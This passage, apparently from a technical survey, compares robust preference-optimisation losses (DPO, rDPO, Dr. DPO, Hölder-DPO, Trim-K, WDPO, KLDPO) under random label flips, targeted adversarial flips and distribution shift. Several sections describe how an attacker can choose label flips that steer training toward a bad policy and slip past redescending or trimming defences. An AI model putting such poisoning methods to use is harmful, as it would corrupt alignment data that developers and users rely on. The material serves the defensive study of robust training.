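| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
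| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO led throughout. Its accuracy lead over DPO was 2.6 points with no added flips and 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped, so most of the lead was there before any flips were added. Wu and colleagues attribute this initial lead to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from the loss being better in general. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% at 40% flips, which is odd because flipping labels cannot add information and its accuracy fell by seven points.

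### Redescending losses

Statisticians describe an estimator's sensitivity to bad data with an influence function, which measures how fast the estimate changes as one adds a tiny share of contamination. For the mean, a single point's influence grows without limit as the point moves away from the rest of the data. For the median, the influence is bounded, but a distant point still has as much influence as a nearby one. An estimator is redescending if the influence falls back to zero, so a sufficiently extreme point has no effect.

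*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) shows why the difference matters when a fixed share of the data is bad. Suppose 90% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and 10% lie far above it. As the sample grows, its median converges to about 0.14 instead of 0. Tukey's redescending estimator converges to 0, but only if the outliers lie far from the good data and the spread of the good data is estimated reasonably well. Contamination biases the usual robust estimates of that spread.

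Fujisawa and colleagues apply this idea to preference pairs. They consider a case where the policy strongly prefers one response and a flipped label favours the other, so that the margin z goes to minus infinity. The weight DPO's gradient gives the flipped label, σ(−z), then approaches 1. For cDPO the weight approaches 1 − ε, and for rDPO it approaches (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.33 at ε = 0.2. None of these weights goes to zero, so Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that these methods limit the influence of extreme errors but don't remove it.

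They say the same of Dr. DPO, but this appears to be a mistake. Its pull is σ(−z) times σ(z)^(1/β′), divided by the average of σ(z)^(1/β′) over the dataset. On a flipped pair, σ(z) goes to zero while the clean pairs keep the average well above zero, so the pull also goes to zero. Averaging over the flipped pairs alone gives a non-zero limit, because the average then cancels the σ(z)^(1/β′) factor.

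Their own method, Hölder-DPO, starts from the observation that DPO fits the model's label probabilities to the data by minimising a KL divergence, which is very sensitive to labels that the model considers nearly impossible. They replace it with a less sensitive measure, the density power divergence. The loss for a pair becomes

−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ), with γ > 0,

and its pull on the margin is γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ σ(−z)². The factor σ(z)^γ sends the pull to zero when the policy firmly contradicts the label. At γ = 1 this is the squared loss of Square χPO, up to a constant.

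The table compares each loss's pull with its pull on an undecided pair, where z = 0:

| Loss | z = 3 | z = −3 | z = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL worst case, τ = 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 22,000 |
| DPO | 0.09 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00000003 |

At the default γ = 2, Hölder-DPO also tolerates random flips, whether or not the flipped pairs are extreme, because its loss is symmetric. The loss is 2s³ − 3s² with s = σ(z), and its values at z and −z always add up to −1.

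Fujisawa and colleagues first repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2 large, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. With 40% of labels flipped, its reward was 0.90 for γ = 1, 0.94 for γ = 2 and between 0.94 and 0.96 for γ from 4 to 8. The lower reward at γ = 1 fits the symmetry explanation, since the squared loss isn't symmetric. But the losses for γ from 4 to 8 aren't symmetric either, and they did at least as well as γ = 2. Strongly discounting contradicted labels probably helps even without symmetry when every clean label is clear.

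They next used a curated version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which replies written by GPT-4 replace poor ones. Hölder-DPO won most often with both models they tried, and with Phi-2, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, its replies slightly outperformed GPT-4's. A third test used multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the preferred replies in the dataset:

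| Win rate | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO, the two methods that discount contradicted labels, score highest with both models. Hölder-DPO leads Dr. DPO by less than three points. rDPO, which increases the influence of every label, does slightly worse than DPO.

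The flips added in these experiments were all random, but an attacker can choose flips that never become extreme. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, a single comparison of a₂ with a₃ determines the weight on a feature, so no other label contradicts the flipped one. The policy fits the flipped label, the loss on that label falls, and a redescending method does not discount it.

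## Which guarantees carry over from one threat to another?

A redescending loss can withstand thousands of random label flips and still miss one well-chosen flip. A guarantee usually carries over to a new threat if that threat is a special case of the old one, and a few lines of algebra or a small example are often enough to check whether it does. Unless stated otherwise, the results below hold for linear rewards or log-linear policies.

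### From an adversary to random flips

An adversary who may change any αn labels could pick them by rolling dice. A guarantee that holds whatever he does therefore covers random flips too, as long as there are no more than αn of them. With 10,000 pairs and a flip rate of 10%, we expect 1,000 flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sums of independent random quantities, puts the number with 99% confidence at no more than

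1,000 + √(10,000 · ln(100)/2) ≈ 1,152.

The exact binomial figure is lower, about 1,070. A guarantee for α = 11.6% therefore covers random flips at 10%, but its chance of failure rises by one percentage point. For a million pairs, α = 10.2% is enough.

Huber's mixture needs no such allowance if it applies to each label separately. Each label then comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability α, and that distribution may produce the opposite of the label the annotator would have given.

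A guarantee against adversarial corruption also holds for random flips, but with the same error floor, so a learner who knows that the errors are random should use a method that corrects for them. In the 68% comparison, trimming settled at 85%, while rDPO recovered the true 80%. A method built for an adversary cannot assume that the errors follow a pattern, so it cannot subtract them. For a flip rate of 10% and 10,000 pairs, the floor is of order 0.1, whereas the error of the random-flip correction is of order 1.25/√10,000 ≈ 0.013. Both figures leave out the same kinds of constants.

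### From random flips to an adversary

Zhou and colleagues treat both threats in one analysis, and they come to random flips by way of privacy. Randomised response, which flips labels on purpose with probability ε, gives "local label privacy" with budget b if no recorded label is more than e^b times as likely under one true preference as under the other. Here the ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, so

ε = 1/(e^b + 1).

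At a flip rate of ε = 0.3, seeing a recorded preference for A raises the odds that the person really preferred A by a factor of at most 2.3. The dataset looks the same whether a privacy mechanism or a tired annotator flipped the labels, so a theorem about one case also applies to the other. Deliberate label randomization may become common, since *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO on production-scale models under a strict privacy constraint.

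For log-linear policies, the loss that Zhou and colleagues use is the rDPO loss up to rescaling. They prove that, under random flips alone, the suboptimality gap shrinks like 1/√n. Chowdhury and colleagues had shown only n^(−1/4) for the general case, which doesn't assume that the data cover every feature. For n = 100,000 pairs, these rates give 0.003 and 0.056 respectively, ignoring constants.

Once an adversary can change αn labels, the error has a floor, for the same reason as with trimmed likelihood. Random variation in the uncorrupted labels mostly cancels in the average gradient, but the corrupted labels can all shift it in the same direction, by up to α in total, however large n is.

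That is the floor when coverage is uniform. When it isn't, the floor rises to √α, because the adversary can concentrate corruption on a direction that few pairs cover, as in the earlier example where only 4% of pairs carried information about one weight.

The floor also depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the random flips. The numbers are for ε = 0.3 and α = 1%, without constants:

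| What happens to the labels | Floor with uniform coverage | Floor without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips only | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary, then random flips | α = 0.01 | √α = 0.10 |
| Random flips, then adversary | α/(1 − 2ε) = 0.025 | √α/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25 |

If an adversary acts at both stages, the floors add. The bounds that assume uniform coverage apply to the estimated weights and to RLHF, while those that don't also apply to DPO, provided the data cover every policy in the class.

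### Why an attack after the noise does more damage

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) follows from the rDPO gradient. Write k = ε/(1 − 2ε) for the constant pull that rDPO adds to every label, v for the feature difference between A and B, and z for the margin in favour of A. A label for A pulls the weights along v with strength σ(−z) + k. If someone reverses it, it pulls along −v with strength σ(z) + k. The total change is

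[σ(−z) + k + σ(z) + k] v = (1 + 2k) v = v/(1 − 2ε),

because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. In DPO k is zero, and the change is v, the constant shift (up to the factor β) that Yang and colleagues use to rank pairs. One chosen flip therefore moves the rDPO gradient 2.5 times as far as the DPO gradient at ε = 0.3, and 5 times as far at ε = 0.4. The factor is the same for every pair, so it would leave the Trim-K ranking unchanged.

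If the adversary acts before the random flips, the flips shrink its change and the correction only scales that change back up to v, as in the earlier privacy example.

Whether the adversary acts before or after the random flips can decide which reply wins. Suppose A beats B in 60% of honest labels, the flip rate is 30%, and the adversary may change 5% of the labels. If the adversary acts first, A's share falls to 55%, the random flips bring it to 52%, and correcting for the flips returns it to 55%. If the adversary acts last, the random flips first cut A's share to 54%, the adversary lowers it to 49%, and the same correction gives 47.5%, so B wins.

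The correction did not cause this, since an uncorrected fit to the final file would also favour B. The random flips had reduced A's lead from 20 points to 8, which the adversary could overturn with a budget too small to overturn the original lead. No method can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Random flips at a rate of ε = 30% turn true win rates of 37.5% and 62.5% into 45% and 55%, and an adversary with a budget of α = 5% can then turn both into 50%. True rates 2α/(1 − 2ε) = 25 points apart therefore become indistinguishable, compared with 2α = 10 points without random flips.

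Zhou and colleagues suspect that, without uniform coverage, their factor is too pessimistic and could be replaced by √(1/(1 − 2ε)). The thin-direction argument also suggests this smaller factor. Random flips weaken the honest lead, so the same budget can cancel it on 1/(1 − 2ε) times as many pairs, and the error grows with the square root of the share of pairs where it is cancelled. At ε = 0.3, the factor would be 1.6 instead of 2.5.

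They also compared the two orders on GPT-2 large. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious reply labelled as preferred and a risky one. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters then compared rDPO's answers with those of the model before preference training. The averages are over five runs with 10% corruption:

| Random flip rate | Corruption first | Corruption last |
|---|---|---|
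| 27% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 38% | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The gap widens with the flip rate, as the theory predicts, although the first difference is within the variation between runs. However, the corrupted labels were chosen at random, so the experiment did not test an attack. At the higher flip rate, corrupting last leaves about 44% of the labels wrong, compared with about 40% when corrupting first. This difference may explain much of the result.

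### A weaker adversary and general policies

The floor can fall from √α to α without uniform coverage if the adversary cannot concentrate its changes. Under the version of Huber's model that applies to each label separately, Zhou and colleagues proved floors for Square χPO of √α when corruption comes before the random flips and √(α/(1 − 2ε)) when it comes after. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) lower these to α and α/(1 − 2ε) for the same algorithm. Neither set of bounds is limited to log-linear policies.

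The improvement comes from treating the squared loss more carefully. The earlier proof bounded the squared prediction error by a multiple of α, so the error was of order √α. But when the two labels are coded as +1 and −1, the average label on any pair can move by at most 2α under this model. Squared loss fits averages, so its predictions also move by about 2α, and the squared error is only about 4α². If the corruption follows the random flips, the correction multiplies the shift by 1/(1 − 2ε). Weng and colleagues cite matching lower bounds from simpler problems, so neither floor can be improved except for the coverage factor. They find the same two floors when the learner collects labels in rounds during training, even if the corruption depends on earlier rounds. Because the logistic loss has no upper limit, it remains open what it can guarantee under Huber corruption.

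None of this helps against the contractor, who concentrated his changes on the refund pairs. Covering those changes would require an α of about 0.69, but the theorem requires α below 0.5. A guarantee for label-by-label contamination at 0.5% therefore doesn't carry over to an adversary who changes 0.5% of the file.

### From shift to corruption

The guarantee that distributionally robust training gives for shifted populations can also carry over to corrupted data. If the ball of distributions around the corrupted data contains the clean distribution P₀, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the loss under P₀.

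A guarantee that holds over a KL ball around a preference file usually doesn't carry over to reversed labels, because the ball contains only reweighted versions of the file. If each pair has one label, reversing a record in which A beat B removes "A beat B" from the file, and no reweighting can bring it back. By the general definition that Blanchet and colleagues state, the original file's divergence from the altered one is then infinite. Even one reversed label among 100,000 therefore puts the original file outside every KL ball of finite radius around the altered file.

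A KL ball around the corrupted data can contain the clean data if the adversary has only added records. When a share α of the records is fake, the honest ones are all still there, so removing the fakes and multiplying the honest records' weights by 1/(1 − α) recovers the clean data. The KL divergence of the clean data from the corrupted data is −ln(1 − α), or 0.105 for α = 10%, so the ball needs at least that radius. The ball can also contain the clean data under random flips if every pair has very many labels. Each outcome then keeps at least 1 − ε of its clean probability, where ε is the flip rate, so a radius of −ln(1 − ε) suffices.

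The worst-case losses for other balls follow from formulas that *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) collects for contamination after training. The policy in the earlier example has a loss of 0.2 on 80% of pairs and 1.2 on the other 20%, and we assume here that limits on the margins keep every possible loss below 5.

| The worst case may | The clean data are in the ball if someone | Worst-case loss |
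|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of the file | Added fake pairs, up to 10% of the file | 0.42 |
| Add 10% of anything | Removed up to 10% of the honest pairs | 0.86 |
| Replace 10% (total variation) | Replaced up to 10% of the pairs | 0.88 |

An adversary who reverses labels replaces records, so only the last ball is certain to contain the original file. The loss bound for that ball is more than double the policy's average loss of 0.40 on the file, and it would be infinite without a limit on the margins. Chen and colleagues handle the same difficulty by confining the contamination to a region that holds most of the data and bounding the rest separately. The total variation method described earlier only reweights the pairs in the file. Its worst-case loss here is 0.50, which no longer bounds the clean loss if someone has reversed labels.

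Even a valid bound can be uninformative. The reference policy has a margin of zero on every pair, so its loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 under every distribution. The best robust policy therefore has a worst-case loss of at most 0.69, which guarantees only that it fits the clean labels no worse on average than an untrained policy. Such a bound can hold even when a targeted attack succeeds. If the company's policy learns the contractor's reversed preference about refunds, its loss on honest refund labels is 1.14 instead of 0.58. Refunds make up 1% of the file, so the average loss on clean labels rises by less than 0.006.

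Robust training also does not recover the clean reward. In the comparison with a true win rate of 80% and an observed rate of 68%, a total variation ball of radius 0.2 produced a prediction of 50%. Jian and Yang count noisy feedback among the causes of label shift, but their loss, ℓ(z) + ρ_S · max(z, 0), also pulls the prediction toward 50%. With ρ_S = 0.2 it fits a win rate of 0.8 × 0.68 = 54%, which is further from the truth than the 68% fitted by plain DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* uses a label ball that is also meant to cover "other forms of noise", but it cannot correct a reversed label if the pair has only one vote.

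Caution can still be useful when the labels are bad enough. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to rankings of several responses, keeping the responses fixed and letting the ranking vary. The robust loss splits into the ordinary ranking loss and a worst-case ranking loss. It was most useful when the rankings had structured errors, especially severe errors about which response belonged at the top. For two responses, mixing the losses with weights 1 − ρ and ρ gives

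(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρ · max(ℓ(z), ℓ(−z)) = ℓ(z) + ρ · max(z, 0),

which is Jian and Yang's loss again. It limits confidence in whatever the labels show, and that helps when they show the wrong thing.

### From corruption to shift

A method that removes all corruption can, at best, recover the annotators' true preferences. In the company's new market, where A wins 32% of comparisons instead of 68%, a policy that always gives A loses 0.75 in reward per reply, although it was the right policy at home. A smaller α or more pairs wouldn't reduce this loss. The file would have been the same if the company had stayed at home, so the learner couldn't discover from the file alone that it should switch to B.

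The same counterexample applies to rDPO and to any other method that targets P₀. The one useful exception is that a corruption guarantee with uniform coverage carries over to any distribution of prompts, so long as people's preferences stay the same and the linear reward is still correct for the new prompts. Zhou and colleagues show that RLHF's suboptimality gap is at most twice the distance between the estimated and true weights. If that distance is Δ and no feature vector is longer than 1, the estimated reward for any reply is off by at most Δ, whatever the prompt. Without uniform coverage, the guarantee no longer carries over, since new prompts may depend on a feature that the old ones hardly tested.

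### Corruption and shift together

The company might have both a dishonest contractor and a new market. Some earlier methods try to cover both dangers with a single, larger ball around the corrupted data. Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks. Without corruption, the method should reduce to ordinary distributionally robust training, and without shift it should reduce to ordinary robust statistics. The enlarged Wasserstein ball they examine fails the second check because, as the allowance for shift goes to zero, training puts all the weight on the 1 − α share of examples with the highest losses, which is the opposite of trimming. The method's error bound also grows with the number of features.

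Their own method keeps the two problems apart. It aims at the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around P₀, and the protection against shift is the penalty ρ‖θ‖ described earlier, which needs no data at all. What remains is to fit a penalised logistic regression to a sample in which an adversary has replaced a share α of the examples. The algorithm does so by repeating three steps:

1. Estimate the average of β_i x_i over the honest examples, where x_i holds an example's features and β_i is a number that tracks the slope of its loss.
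2. Use this estimate and the penalty to update the weights.
3. Update every β_i from the raw data, including the corrupted examples.

The first step uses a robust estimator of the mean. The third is safe because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. A corrupted example cannot make its own β_i very large or affect the β_i of any other example.

With high probability, the result is within order

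σ‖θ*‖√α

of the best worst-case loss, where θ* is the best robust weight vector and σ² limits the variance of the features in every direction. The √α is the usual price of assuming only bounded variance. A share α of honest examples may lie as far as σ/√α from the centre, where together they move the mean by σ√α, and an adversary can add or remove such examples without being obvious. The theorem also assumes features with mean zero, a convex loss with bounded slope, and a sample of order d log d/α, or about 46,000 examples for 100 features and α = 1%, before constants. The learner has to supply α, σ and the length of θ*. There are no assumptions about the labels.

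No published method seems to have extended this to preference data. The closest ones, such as TPO, put noise and shift into the same ball, which Li and colleagues criticise. The first step would be easy, because a linear Bradley-Terry reward model is logistic regression on feature differences, and randomly swapping the order of the two responses gives those differences a mean of zero. The theorem then applies unchanged. But its worst case changes only the features, not the labels, so it would not prepare the company for customers who prefer the other reply. The theorem also bounds only the loss. Turning a loss within √α of the best into a bound on the distance between weights normally takes another square root, which would leave an error of order α^(1/4), or about 0.32 for α = 1%.

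### The transfers compared

In the table, "adversary" means someone who reads the finished file and may change a share α of its labels.

| Guarantee against | New threat | Does it carry over? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Random flips at rate ε | Yes, if α is slightly above ε | A bias that rDPO would remove |
| Label-by-label Huber mixture | Random flips at rate ε | Yes, if α ≥ ε | A bias of order α |
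| Random flips (rDPO) | Adversary acting after the flips | Only with an extra error term | α/(1 − 2ε) with uniform coverage |
| Label-by-label Huber mixture | Adversary | No | He can concentrate on a few pairs |
| Shift, KL ball | Reversed labels, one per pair | No | The original file is outside the ball |
| Shift, KL ball | Added fake pairs | Yes, if ρ ≥ −ln(1 − α) | A limit on the average clean loss, but not the clean reward |
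| Shift, full total variation ball | Adversary | Yes, if ρ ≥ α and margins are bounded | A limit on the average clean loss, but not the clean reward |
| Adversary or random flips | Changed preferences | No | An error that more data cannot reduce |
| Adversary, uniform coverage | New prompts, same preferences | Yes, if the linear reward still holds | The same floor as before |
| Corruption and feature shift together | Changed preferences | No | Labels are fixed in the worst case |

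## What happens when a method meets a threat it was not designed for?

A proof can show that a method's guarantee doesn't carry over to a new threat, but not how badly the method then performs. Yang and colleagues measured this by training ten versions of DPO on four copies of the same preference dataset. They left one copy clean and reversed 30% of the labels in each of the other three, choosing different pairs each time.

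### One file damaged in three ways

The file contains 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small frozen text encoder turns each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and a log-linear policy learns one weight for each number. Every run starts from the same reference policy, which Yang and colleagues had trained separately on the clean labels. Each damaged copy contains 48,000 flips:

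- **Random:** the flips fall on pairs drawn uniformly, and the results are averages over ten draws.
- **Top-impact:** the flips fall on the pairs with the highest Trim-K scores, whose two responses have the most different features.
- **Targeted:** the flips steer DPO towards a chosen bad policy, the mirror image of the clean one on the far side of the reference.

Each flip shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector, so the targeted attacker can calculate the total shift that would make DPO converge to the bad policy. The attacker then flips one pair at a time, choosing the pair whose vector best matches the remaining shift. After the 48,000 flips, about 9% of the total shift remained.

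The score is the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns on the clean file, measured over 100 candidate replies to each of 5,000 new prompts. If there were only two replies and one policy gave them equal probability, a divergence of 0.01 would mean the other policy split them 57–43, 0.1 would mean 71–29, and 1.08 would mean 97–3.

| Method | Clean | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
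|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty on distance from the reference | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
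| Soft Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

On the clean file, rDPO assumes no flips and Trim-K removes no pairs, so both are identical to DPO. On the damaged files, both are given the true number of flips.

Across the ten methods, the ranking under targeted flips is almost the reverse of the ranking under random flips (rank correlation −0.92).

### Why the methods fail

The distances between the learned weights help explain the scores. The attacker's target is 40.3 from the clean weights, and the reference lies halfway between them, about 20.2 from each. Random flips at 30% shrink small reward gaps to about 40% of their true size, so DPO should move about 40% of the way from the reference to the clean weights and stop about 12 away from them. In these runs the divergence is roughly 0.00026 times the squared distance, so the predicted score is 0.038, close to the measured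 0.041. Under the targeted attack, DPO ended 30.7 from the clean weights, farther than the reference it started from, so by this measure the company would have done better not to train at all.

rDPO enlarges whatever lead the labels show, including one that an attacker has created. Knowing the flip rate doesn't help, because the correction also needs the flips to be independent of the pairs, and each chosen flip moves rDPO's gradient 2.5 times as far as DPO's. The final weights of rDPO and Dr. DPO were between 54 and 58 from the clean ones, so both methods ended further away than the attacker's own target.

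Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. It gives less weight to labels that have a high loss under the current policy, so the outcome depends on which labels the policy fits first. Targeted flips reinforce one another because the attacker chose them to push the policy in a common direction. Once the policy fits them, the unflipped labels that push the other way have high losses and lose influence. The top-impact attack probably works in a similar way. When two responses have very different features, a small change in the policy's parameters produces a large margin, so Dr. DPO soon gives high weight to the labels that the attacker flipped.

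Dr. DPO also scores worse than DPO under random flips, which makes sense because at the setting used here it learns which response wins but exaggerates the margin. The same exaggeration should make it differ from DPO on the clean file, but its score there is close to zero, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

Methods that reverse suspicious labels could fail in a similar way. RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, starts from an ordinary DPO fit and lowers the reliability it assigns to labels that this fit contradicts, sometimes so far that it treats them as reversed. Reversing every label and every reliability leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the initial fit determines which of two opposite readings of the data the method adopts. Their consistency theorem allows flips that depend on the features, but it assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction. A successful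 targeted attack could make the fit point the wrong way, and RW-DPO would then start to reverse uncorrupted labels.

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes. Its score of 0.018 in the top-impact attack equals its score when it removes the same pairs from the clean file, so the only error comes from the lost data. In the targeted attack, only 20,232 of the 48,000 flips, or 42%, are among the removed pairs. Trim-K therefore discards 27,768 honest pairs and keeps 27,768 flipped ones, which lowers the share of wrong labels only from 30% to 25%. Pairs with large feature differences also constrain the weights most, so losing so many honest ones may explain why Trim-K does slightly worse than undefended DPO, a result its theorem permits.

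Yang and colleagues also compared Trim-K's ranking with removing the same number of pairs at random, using the distance penalty in both cases. Random removal scored 0.028 worse in the top-impact attack and 0.009 worse in the targeted one, but 0.004 better under random flips and 0.009 better on the clean data. In these tests, ranking the pairs by impact helped only when someone was attacking the data.

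### Are WDPO and KLDPO protected, or just standing still?

WDPO and KLDPO, the two methods built for distribution shift, score between 0.089 and 0.107 on all four files. However, a policy that ignored the data would also score the same on every file, so we need to compare them with the untrained reference. Yang and colleagues do not report the reference's score, but we can estimate it from its distance to the clean weights. Two of their runs ended 21.2 and 21.5 from those weights and scored 0.118 and 0.123. Scaling these scores down to the reference's distance of 20.2 gives about 0.11.

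When no labels are corrupted, WDPO and KLDPO score only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the starting policy, so their steadiness seems to come mostly from staying close to it.

The versions that Yang and colleagues implemented explain why. For a log-linear policy, WDPO's gradient penalty becomes

2ρβ² · (average of σ(−z)²) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖²,

which is a penalty on distance from the reference. With ρ = 0.01, β = 1 and margins near zero, it equals 0.005‖θ − θ_ref‖². The plain regularised control uses 0.0005‖θ − θ_ref‖², so at the start of training WDPO's penalty is ten times as strong.

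KLDPO reaches a similar result by reweighting the pairs. It multiplies each pair's gradient by e^((ℓ − average ℓ)/0.05), capped at 10. Early in training, a pair reaches the cap when the policy contradicts its label by a margin of only 0.23, while a pair whose label the policy supports by the same margin gets a weight of about 0.11. As soon as the policy begins to favour one side, the pairs labelled for the other side therefore get more weight and pull it back.

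The regularised control shows the same trade-off with a weaker penalty. It scores better than WDPO when trained on the clean file (0.069 against 0.096, where lower is better) and worse under the targeted attack (0.130 against 0.103). Adding Trim-K to the control lowers the targeted score by another 9%, so the penalty provides most of the protection.

Staying close to the reference policy can still be a sensible defence if the reference is trustworthy, as it was here because it came from clean labels. A company whose only preference file had been tampered with could not train such a reference from that file, and staying close to a bad reference would preserve the reference's faults.

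### How far these results reach

Because 30% is such a severe budget, Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with smaller ones on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They started from a reference with all weights at zero and compared policies on only two replies per prompt, so these scores are on a different scale. For Stanford Human Preferences they were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with the penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with the penalty |
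|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |

At an attack budget of 5%, the penalty does more harm than the attack. On Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, it still does more harm than good at 10% and helps only from 20%. In a related test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each policy with the clean one on held-out pairs. Without the penalty, the best K for Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs. They did not test rDPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO or KLDPO against these smaller attacks, so the large failures in the main table may not occur at more plausible budgets.

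The main table also reports only one targeted attack, aimed at ordinary DPO. An attacker who knew that the company used WDPO could choose different pairs to flip. The attack may not be the strongest one against DPO either, because its selection rule, as printed, ranks pairs by the absolute value of their alignment with the missing shift. It can therefore select flips that push in the wrong direction.

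The features are also crude. In 35,256 pairs, or 22% of the training file, the two responses have identical features, probably because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens and a long prompt leaves no room for the response. Because the features are identical, flipping the labels of these pairs has no effect. Random flips still reverse 30% of the other pairs, but an attacker who uses the same number of flips only on those pairs can reverse 38% of them.

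The measure has two weaknesses. First, it shows how far a policy is from clean DPO but not whether the policy's replies are good, and a method could move away from clean DPO by correcting clean DPO's mistakes. Second, 98 of the 100 candidate replies are drawn at random from the training file, so nearly all of them answer a different question.

The main results are for log-linear policies. Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural network, with eight hidden units on top of frozen features, and found much the same order in a targeted attack at 30%: 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. They did not test the other methods in this setting. They also did not test any method on a population with different preferences, so the experiment can't show whether WDPO and KLDPO do what they were designed to do.

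### Other experiments that cross threats

Xu and colleagues tested methods for uniform flips on flips that depend on the features of a pair. They generated a random rule that turns these features into a flip probability, then reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8. Some kinds of pairs thus had only wrong labels, even when most labels in the file were correct. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test pairs correctly:

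| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, rDPO | Dialogue, DPO | Dialogue, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 58.6% | 56.8% |

rDPO's advantage shrinks as the structured flips increase, and at 40% rDPO ranks fewer pairs correctly than DPO. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding, although the failure is much milder here. The results for the quality of generated text are less clear. At 40% on the dialogue data, rDPO's replies beat the starting model's 54% of the time, compared with 27% for DPO's, while on UltraFeedback DPO's replies beat the starting model's more often, 64% of the time compared with 58% for rDPO's.

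*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests Dr. DPO at noise levels below and above one half. With 30% of the preferences reversed, GPT-4o-mini preferred Dr. DPO's replies to the dataset's chosen ones 38.8% of the time, against 36.2% for DPO. With 60% reversed, the rates fell to 25.5% for Dr. DPO and 27.0% for DPO. Dr. DPO gives more weight to the labels that fit best, which helps when most labels are correct and hurts when most are wrong, as on the refund pairs that the contractor attacked.

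Wu and colleagues' results on random flips are compatible with Yang and colleagues', although they appear to conflict. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Dr. DPO beat rDPO at every noise level, as measured by ranking accuracy and win rates. Exaggerating a correct preference does not lower ranking accuracy, but it increases the divergence from clean DPO. Which method looks better therefore depends partly on whether the size of a reward gap matters.

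*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) covers more kinds of damage, but with small networks that choose among four artificial items instead of writing text. It compares "standard" DPO with an anchored version that measures preferences relative to a reference policy. Ordinary DPO already uses a reference, and with yes-or-no labels, Wang's anchored loss for pairs is the DPO loss, apart from a choice of scale. The comparison therefore mainly shows what DPO loses without the reference. The scores below give the average probability assigned to the truly best item at the heaviest level of each kind of damage. Guessing would score 0.25.

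| Damage | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rewards with 20% outliers | 0.418 | 0.675 |
| Rewards with heavy-tailed noise | 0.508 | 0.714 |
| 20% of winners flipped | 0.559 | 0.702 |
| Clean training data, shifted contexts at test time | 0.705 | 0.755 |

The reference helps in all four cases, though least under shift. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, it was trained on clean data, so staying close to it adds information that the damaged labels lack. The two experiments differ on random flips, where Yang and colleagues' penalty did more harm than good. Wang's networks were trained for 80 passes over the data, long enough to memorise wrong labels, which is much harder for a linear model with 384 weights and 160,000 pairs.

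Wang also compared a fixed reference with one that moves to the current policy every five epochs. The moving reference did better in three of four scenarios, but the fixed one did slightly better under distribution shift, so the better choice seems to depend on the threat.

### What papers claim and what they test

Several papers that promise protection against shift or an adversary test it with uniform random flips.

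| Source | Threat it names | What the experiments change |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Worst-case distributions of pairs | Random swaps of 10% to 40% of labels |
| *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | Preferences that shift between training and use | The same 30% or 60% reversal for every preference |
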